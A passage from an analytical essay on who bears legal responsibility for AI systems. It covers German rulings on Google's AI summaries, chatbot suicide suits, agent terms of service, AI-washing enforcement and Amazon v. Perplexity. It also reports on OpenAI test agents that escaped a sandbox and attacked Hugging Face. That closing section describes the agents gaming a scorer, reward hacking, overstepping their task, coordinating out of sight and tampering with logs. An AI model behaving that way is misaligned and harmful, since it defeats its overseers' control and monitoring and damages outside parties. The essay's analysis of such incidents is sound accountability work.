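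The Munich judges worried about the same kind of gap that Lin did. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy, because it could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made.

The court held Google responsible for the summary as Google's own statement. Google could still rely on freedom of expression, but the judges gave it less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and was not anybody's conviction. These positions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for publishing an opinion that nobody holds. However, they leave Google with a speaker's responsibility and only part of a speaker's protection.

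Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling does not establish that Google would owe damages, because an injunction of this kind does not require fault. The judges also did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google announced an appeal in June. Google says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way the summaries display web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google has not explained how it distinguishes the two.

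#### The perfume company in Berlin

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, Google won a case in Berlin. A perfume company had objected that when users asked for "scent twins" of its brands, Google's summaries listed cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The company claimed that Google had infringed its trade marks and competed unfairly.

LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, rejected both the trade mark claim and the unfair competition claim against Google. A company infringes an EU trade mark only if it uses the mark itself, in its own commercial communication, and controls that use. The judges saw the summaries as merely a new format for search results, reasoning that users do not expect Google to create its own content and that a summary's content depends on what other people have published. Google also showed advertisements for imitations above some of the summaries,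 but the judges did not think this turned the summaries into Google's own advertising. The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors.

Differences in law and fact partly explain the contrast, which the law firm Grünecker also examines in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin case concerned trade marks rather than reputation, and nobody there seems to have argued that the AI had invented a connection, as it had in Munich. A court could hold Google responsible for what a summary adds to its sources but not for what it repeats from them.

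The courts still disagree about Google's control. The Munich judges relied on Google's influence over the algorithms, while the Berlin judges found it had no decisive influence over the content. Google designs the system but does not choose each sentence, so both findings are partly right. Courts will have to decide which kind of control matters for each type of claim.

Schneier compares Google to a newspaper that hires people to write summaries, and argues that using software instead should not reduce Google's liability. He thinks internet companies have long presented themselves as either carriers of other people's words or publishers, whichever suits them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. An American court would therefore also have to decide whether a false summary is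 Google's own information or the websites'.

Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. That is probably too high, because some searches are likely to produce no summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but some are not. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

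### Character.AI and ChatGPT

Families have also sued chatbot developers over the deaths of relatives. These cases involve long private conversations, and the developer can say that the user helped produce the words.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, arguing that the app was a defective product.

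Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service, not a product. It also argued that the chatbots' words were speech that its users had a First Amendment right to receive. By relying on its users' rights, the company could claim protection for the words without saying who had spoken them. Garcia could have held the company responsible for what the characters told her son if it had named itself as the speaker, and naming the chatbot would have required it to explain how software could have a right to free speech.

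In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, saying the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also allowed the product liability claims that concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction is harder to apply to a character's manner than to age checks, because a developer's design choices affect what its chatbots say.

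Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's doubts about whether a chatbot's output is speech. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies the same month, accusing it of endangering children.

#### Raine v. OpenAI

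Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its November response, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

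This is the tool description that Tesla used against McGee, except that OpenAI relies on its terms of service where Tesla relied on a driver's manual. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had designed it to work. Under California product law, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. OpenAI's rule against self-harm makes that hard to show, because it suggests the company expected some users to try. The reminders to seek help are better evidence for OpenAI, since they concern what the product did. But they also raise the question of why the conversations continued after so many warnings.

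Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so OpenAI cannot say that she broke its terms, but it can still argue that her son caused her death.

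### Comparing the disputes

Judges deciding who was responsible mostly asked what job the system did and for whom. Rivers called the chatbot part of a website and Lin wrote of an "automated agent", but both focused on the system's job rather than the label. Air Canada's chatbot was informing the airline's customers, and Workday's software was allegedly screening applicants for employers. This approach does not always produce one answer. The Munich judges thought Google's AI was answering a question, while the Berlin judges thought it was presenting search results.

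Only Air Canada tried anything close to the autonomous-AI defence. In the Workday and Google cases, the plaintiffs stressed how much the AI did by itself. Mobley alleged that Workday's software made hiring decisions, and the publisher and the perfume company said that Google's AI composed its answers independently. Workday replied that its system did what employers had set it to do, and Google replied that its system passed on what websites had published. A system's technical autonomy can be a reason to hold its supplier liable, because other people are then responsible for less of the decision.

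The successful defences were narrower. Google won in Berlin because trade mark law requires a particular kind of use, and Workday defeated the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing intent. The need to prove intent may continue to protect companies when software produces a discriminatory result that nobody planned, which is why disparate impact claims matter so much to applicants.

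Arguments about what users agreed to, or could have checked, apply only if the injured person was a user. Moffatt could at least have opened the linked page, but the Munich publisher had no way to make strangers check what Google told them about it.

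## What advertisements promise and contract terms take back

Tesla advertised cars that drove themselves but instructed owners in the manual to keep watching the road. Similarly, companies that sell AI agents use the launch page to describe how much the agent does by itself and the terms of use to make the customer responsible for its actions.

### OpenAI's agents and their terms

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September 2026. A dot with access to a user's accounts can send email and make purchases. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* include "Dots can work on their own" and "You're always in control". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work towards a user's goals around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

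In December, OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities" and "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

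Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated 13 November), users are "responsible for actions they [the dots] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also give clear instructions, set limits, review what the dots do and write, and monitor their own accounts.

OpenAI also sells agents to businesses. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes software that a team builds once and shares, for work such as preparing reports and answering messages. Another product, Presence, is closer to a digital worker. OpenAI says each deployment starts with a specific job, such as resolving billing problems, and the agent gets only the information and access that job requires. But OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts.

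| Product | Who acts, in the marketing | Who must supervise | Who bears losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | The dots, which "can work on their own" | The user, who owes "oversight appropriate to the task" | The user, who is "responsible for transactions made on your behalf" |
| Workspace agents | The agents, which "keep working even when you're not" | The customer, which sets "permissions and controls" | The customer, although OpenAI covers some intellectual property claims |
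| Presence | The agent, which can "resolve issues" and "take approved actions" | The customer, which "sets the policies" and decides when a person takes over | Probably the customer, unless it has negotiated other terms |

The promises and the terms are mostly compatible. A human assistant can take responsibility for a manager's travel while the manager still answers to the company for the cost. OpenAI also mentions supervision in its marketing. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what dots may do on their own and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

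The advertisements and contract terms are harder to reconcile on how much supervision a dot needs. OpenAI sells dots as a way to free the user's time and attention, but the user has to spend some of both on every action they review. Oversight "appropriate to the task" could mean reading every email before it goes out or looking through a list once a week.

Suppose a user lets her dot reorder office supplies for up to $200 a month, and it buys ink for a printer she no longer owns. She set a sensible limit and the dot kept to it, but the terms still make her responsible for the purchase and tell her to raise errors with her bank or payment provider. The section on dots doesn't promise her a refund, even if the model caused the mistake. There is a case for this, since she chose the limit and OpenAI cannot know which printer she owns, but only OpenAI can correct a fault in the model.

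Elsewhere in the same terms, OpenAI makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps", which connect ChatGPT to other services. A restaurant reservation that ChatGPT makes through an app is therefore the user's action, while one made by a dot is the dot's action. The apps clause describes a tool and the clause on dots describes an agent, but the user is responsible under both. OpenAI therefore gains little in its contracts from choosing one description over the other, and the agent description matters more in its marketing.

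OpenAI does promise to cover legal losses for Enterprise customers, and for developers who build on its models, when someone claims that the output infringes their intellectual property. The exclusions from this indemnity include customers who should have known about the infringement, switched off safety features or altered the output. The indemnity also excludes anything OpenAI offers as a beta or preview.

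OpenAI's indemnity could cover a company whose agent generated a brochure picture that infringed a photographer's copyright. It would not help if the agent sent the brochure to the wrong customers or ordered 10,000 copies too many. OpenAI has agreed to bear part of the risk from its systems' output, but much less of the risk from their actions. The service terms offer Plus subscribers no similar indemnity.

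All three products come from one company, so they may not be typical of the industry. Anthropic's terms have at least one comparable clause. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms of service, users should make sure they have the authority to let Claude act on another company's service and that doing so complies with that company's terms.

### Nate and the robot lawyer

A customer who accepts OpenAI's terms at least gets an agent that can act on its own. In the clearest cases of AI washing, the seller either had no such system or had not checked that its system worked.

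Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI made the purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case.

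The news site The Information reported in 2022 that people had handled between 60 and 100 per cent of Nate's transactions during the previous year. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023. Prosecutors say investors had put in more than $40 million and lost nearly all of it. The indictment is only an accusation, but if the figures are right, Saniger's statements were false in a way that company records can prove.

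Nate's shoppers might not have noticed whether software or a person filled in the form, since their parcels could arrive either way. It mattered to investors because software can handle a million extra orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. Saniger's claim that the system worked without people therefore affected how profitable investors could expect Nate to become.

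DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to consumers, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It said that people could use the service to sue for assault without a lawyer and quickly produce valid legal documents, and that the service would replace the $200 billion legal industry. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving its customers.

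The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. It did not allege that hidden workers were writing the documents. DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations. The final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence.

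An advertiser needs evidence for a claim like the robot lawyer's before making it, so the lack of testing was enough to fault the advertising, without proof that the product gave bad advice in any particular case. A company such as Workday, which advertised that its software moves job applicants forward automatically, can meet this standard much more easily than one that promises to match a lawyer, because it can demonstrate the function it advertised.

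### Rytr and the users who might misuse it

On the same day, the FTC brought a different kind of case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. A user could type a few words and receive a detailed review with specific claims the user had not supplied. According to the FTC, some subscribers generated hundreds of reviews, and a few generated tens of thousands. In December 2024 the FTC finalized an order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

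The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied its customers with the means to deceive other people. It did not say that Rytr had exaggerated what its software could do, and the feature did write reviews, as advertised. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the agency was punishing a company for what its customers might do with a tool that also had honest uses, such as helping someone describe a product they had really bought.

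One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became the FTC's chairman. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision followed a review of past orders under President Trump's AI Action Plan.

Rytr thus benefited from the tool description, under which the person who posts a false review is responsible for the lie. This argument is strong for a general writing program but weaker for a feature that invents details, because even an honest customer would have to remove them, and no one buys enough things to need tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC's reversal does not help companies in DoNotPay's position, because DoNotPay made its claims itself and could not attribute them to customers' misuse.

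### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, has described its AI agent as a tool to claim a right to use it on Amazon's site. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can find and buy things on Amazon for the user. Amazon does not want it there, and the companies disagree about whether an online shop that lets in a customer must also let in her software.

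The blog Educated Guesswork explains that such agents are hard to exclude because they act as the user, through the same links, buttons and forms. The site doesn't have to provide anything special for them, so they can work whether or not its owner approves.

#### What each company argued

In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was logging into customers' accounts without identifying itself. Amazon had noticed this in August, and accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. It said it required all AI agents to act transparently in its store. When Perplexity refused to comply, Amazon introduced a security measure to restrict the Assistant's access.

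In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. It argued that these businesses also buy things for customers, but that they operate openly and accept that a restaurant or airline may decline to take part. Amazon was thus describing the Assistant as a separate visitor sent by another company. It also said that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience.

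Perplexity answered in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that an AI assistant must be "indistinguishable from you" and that it visits websites with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. It also said that the agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. On this view, a shop willing to serve the user has no reason to ask what software she uses.

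In the same post, as copied in Sneos' *intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), Perplexity says that software used to be a tool, "like a wrench", but is now also becoming labour: "an assistant, an employee, an agent". This weakens its case, because a shop that turns away a customer's employee has not taken away the customer's tool, and shops may often refuse to deal with someone's representative. In court, Perplexity made a more modest comparison, to the Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had itself likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

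Perplexity changed what it compared the Assistant to when it needed the court to see it as an ordinary part of a browser. The two descriptions do not necessarily contradict each other, because both say that the user gives the orders, and software can take over a shopper's work while running inside her browser.

#### The orders

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to give Comet's requests a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

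In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case proceeds. According to JOLT Digest, the judge reasoned that a customer could allow Perplexity to use her account, but that Perplexity lost its right to enter when Amazon withdrew permission. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed.

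On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The judges asked a question that comes before permission, which is who accesses Amazon's computers in the first place. They reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced". They then looked at how it works:

1. The user tells the Assistant to find a product.
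2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page that the browser is showing on her computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser on her computer sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. They thought *Power Ventures* did not settle that question, because the court there had focused on permission and assumed that Power Ventures had gained access.

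Calling the software a "tool" meant that the software was not the one gaining access, but it left open whether Perplexity was, because a tool can serve the company that supplies it as well as the customer who uses it. The judges ruled out Perplexity because of the route the requests took. Ropes & Gray make the same point in their advice to developers, warning that courts may rule differently on an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. The judges said they were not creating a "new legal regime governing agentic AI".

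They also worried that reading the Act as Amazon wished could expose users to criminal liability for shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the ruling's statement that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on 18 August, according to FindLaw. In its petition, it called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 11 September 2026). Amazon has lost the temporary order, but the lawsuit continues because the panel had sent the case back to the district court.

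#### What the ruling leaves to users

Amazon can still forbid AI agents in its terms of service. Ropes & Gray notes that a company that breaks such terms may face claims for breach of contract or unfair competition. Perplexity argues that the Assistant is the customer's instrument and that she is the one visiting Amazon. If so, she has the right to bring the software in, but she may also be the one breaking Amazon's rules and bear some of the responsibility.

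The same reasoning may not protect Dots. Comet's Assistant works through a browser on the user's machine, whereas each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud. If a dot visits a shop from that computer, the shop could argue that OpenAI's machines are contacting its servers directly, which Perplexity's never did. OpenAI could reply that, under its terms, the user gave the dot its goal and its access. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI's contract with the user affects who has entered the shop's servers.

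## Competing accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and took some private data. No customer had asked them to do this. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the models off the internet, but the agents got out. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out.

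Tesla could blame a driver, and Perplexity could point to the shopper who used its software. OpenAI had built these models and was running them itself, so it had no customer to blame. It could say that the models had acted by themselves, that it had run a dangerous test badly, or both.

### OpenAI's statements in July and August

OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out who broke into whose systems. OpenAI (2026) mostly described what the models did, saying they were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". But the company also said it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

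*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Neither that sentence nor the company's statement calls the models rogue.

Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and "an important moment for AI safety" on 24 July. The day before, Greg Brockman, the company's president, had avoided journalists' questions about it, saying the investigation was still under way.

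In an update on 28 July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. A week earlier, the company had called it a "pre-release" model. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI also stressed that the sandbox had no direct internet access and that the models had escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software. All of this may be accurate, but it draws attention away from OpenAI's products and staff.

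The fullest account came on 26 August, in a blog post and a technical report. The post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the incident a "warning shot" and treats it as evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The two documents also contain a good deal about OpenAI's own actions.

| Contributing factor | What the models did | What OpenAI had done |
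|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Looked for ways to pass the test without solving the tasks as intended | Rewarded similar cheating during training, which reinforced it |
| Persistence | Kept working on tasks they could not solve, by increasingly risky means | Set 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and let some agents work on them for far longer than its products allow |
| Communication | Shared findings on an improvised message board | Trained its models to work in teams, and reinforced some unauthorised messaging |
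| Detection | Described much of what they were doing in their written reasoning | Did not run its monitors of that reasoning on these tests |

OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These figures reflect well on OpenAI's products, but they also mean that the company had effective protections and ran the test without them.

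There had been several earlier signs of trouble with the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test. OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that they had advised there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company tightened its controls. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

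OpenAI wrote in its post that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have", which drops the admission of failure and means only that another outcome was possible.

### Excuse or warning

On the published evidence, "no human directed" is accurate, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. The autonomous-AI defence would also require OpenAI to claim that it is therefore not liable, and it did not. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed what it would change.

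The agent description was also useful to companies that defend computer networks and to other AI developers. The defenders need to know that software can now carry out a long intrusion without a human hacker choosing each step. Other developers run similar tests, and OpenAI expects their models, including ones that anybody can download, to become as capable soon. If OpenAI had said only that it had set up a test badly, it would have left out the information that matters most to both groups.

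Other passages read more like excuses. In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had set the tasks and decided how long the agents could work, and its staff had seen the messages in May. One heading still states that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI also uses active verbs for the models, which "exploited" and "bypassed", but writes in the passive that the implications of the early signs "were not yet understood", without identifying who failed to understand them. It is more direct about the safeguards, writing that "we did not extend" them to every internal test.

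Describing the model as an agent also had some commercial value. A model that can break into a well-defended company is very capable, so an apology for what it did by itself can also advertise its abilities. In its first statement, OpenAI encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models.

### Ferguson's objection

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejected the description of AI as an agent at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning the records of what people told a system to do and what it then did. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman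 Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, interpreted him as saying that a system's human operators must answer for it.

Ferguson had also treated AI as a tool in his dissent over the writing assistant Rytr. That description protected Rytr's developer because its customers were the users, but it does not protect OpenAI, which was using its own models. Ferguson was consistent, since in both cases he looked for whoever was using the tool.

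Besides his claim about responsibility, he claimed that the systems did what people told them to do. The published records allow a partial test of that claim.

#### What people told the agents to do

OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks, loosened their safeguards and scored them on success. An expert quoted by Scientific American concluded that the model had done what it was asked to do and had "not gone rogue." Another, quoted by Live Science, blamed the people who relaxed the controls and underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected route.

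But the tasks concerned specific software inside the sandbox, and some agents recorded that Hugging Face was not part of it. One wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." It paused until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no human had given any. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". These notes are part of the audit trail that Ferguson recommended, and they describe agents going beyond their instructions.

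METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR and Redwood also corrected the common account of the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. The two groups found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task, and they spent nearly all their remaining effort on convincing the scorer that they had reached the answers legitimately.

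The agents broke into Hugging Face to hide their cheating. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the intrusion could not have raised any agent's score. That makes it hard to describe the agents as simply following orders.

Ferguson's account becomes stronger if "told" includes what OpenAI rewarded. During training, for example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received the reward. OpenAI had unintentionally taught the agent to depart from its instructions. Nobody ordered the later attack, but it resulted partly from how OpenAI had trained the model.

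Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in July that the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell" (WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). He was talking about how little help the agents needed, whereas the expert who thought the AI had "not gone rogue" was talking about where their goal came from.

#### Gaps in the record

OpenAI's report does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard wording that a company can use or change. Ferguson's case would be stronger if OpenAI had told the agents to succeed by any means, and weaker if it had told them to stay inside the sandbox. METR and Redwood may have seen the prompt in the transcripts, but the public cannot compare the agents' conduct with their exact instructions.

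Audit trails are also less reliable when the system under investigation can access them. METR and Redwood describe a large effort by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. It found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers as well as the automatic scorer. Ferguson's advice therefore still holds here if OpenAI found all the attempts.

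The independent study by METR and Redwood has a narrower scope than OpenAI's own report because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but little evidence of why staff let the tests continue in June, a decision for which the public has only OpenAI's account.

### The official inquiries

Within a week of Ferguson's speech, his agency, the FTC, had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and METR. Zweifel-Keegan writes that it reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes. The FTC is investigating one of the two groups whose work is the main independent evidence about the intrusion. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news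 of the investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House. The FTC may be able to enforce those promises if the companies break them.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as gaining access to other networks, but the coalition blames OpenAI for running it without adequate safeguards or oversight.

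The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. That argument depends on whether a model that a company is still testing counts as research once it has entered somebody else's computers, not on whether the AI is an agent or a tool.

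### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's main claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST means software, but the legal meaning of "agent" makes the claim more forceful.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and engaged in unfair business practices. It says that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To accept the claim about the agents, a court would have to decide that software can know something in the legal sense. The claim about employees and officers is more conventional because it concerns people. The decision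 of 27 June helps LASST, since staff knew by then that agents were misusing the test environment. But OpenAI says nobody there connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident, though it does not claim to have been hacked. It wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he wants the law to trace such harms back to "a responsible human" or company. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group cites a California statute barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

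Other plaintiffs describe AI as an agent to show that it is dangerous. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over a series of incidents. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies' models "acted without human intervention". The plaintiffs treat this lack of human involvement as the companies' fault rather than as an excuse for them.

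#### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. At a press conference, he refused to let people "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about how safely it tests its models. It is seeking a court order to end the harm, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

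The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the intrusion "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It also refers to "autonomous AI agents" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These descriptions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for an attack it did not order if it carelessly released the agents that carried it out.

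The state also argues that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims can be consistent, because people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting its details. Someone who leaves a gate open can expect the cattle to get onto the road without knowing which car might hit them.

California and OpenAI mainly disagree about whether the intrusion was foreseeable. OpenAI can point out that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. The state can reply that the company was testing the models' ability to find flaws, so it had reason to expect them to find some in the sandbox. The signs in May and June make OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected" harder to defend, because by July its agents had already reached the internet and taken over part of its testing infrastructure.

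One of the state's allegations does not fit OpenAI's published account. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In July, however, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. In August it added that an internal alert on 19 July had led it to the connection, and that it then informed Hugging Face. Both accounts could be partly true, since Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. But if OpenAI told the attorney general that it learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face, and told the public that its own staff had discovered it, then the company contradicted itself on a fact that matters to the case.

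The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted letters. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the further allegation that the company withheld details of other incidents. If that is right, OpenAI still has the fullest account of who did what.

#### OpenAI's replies

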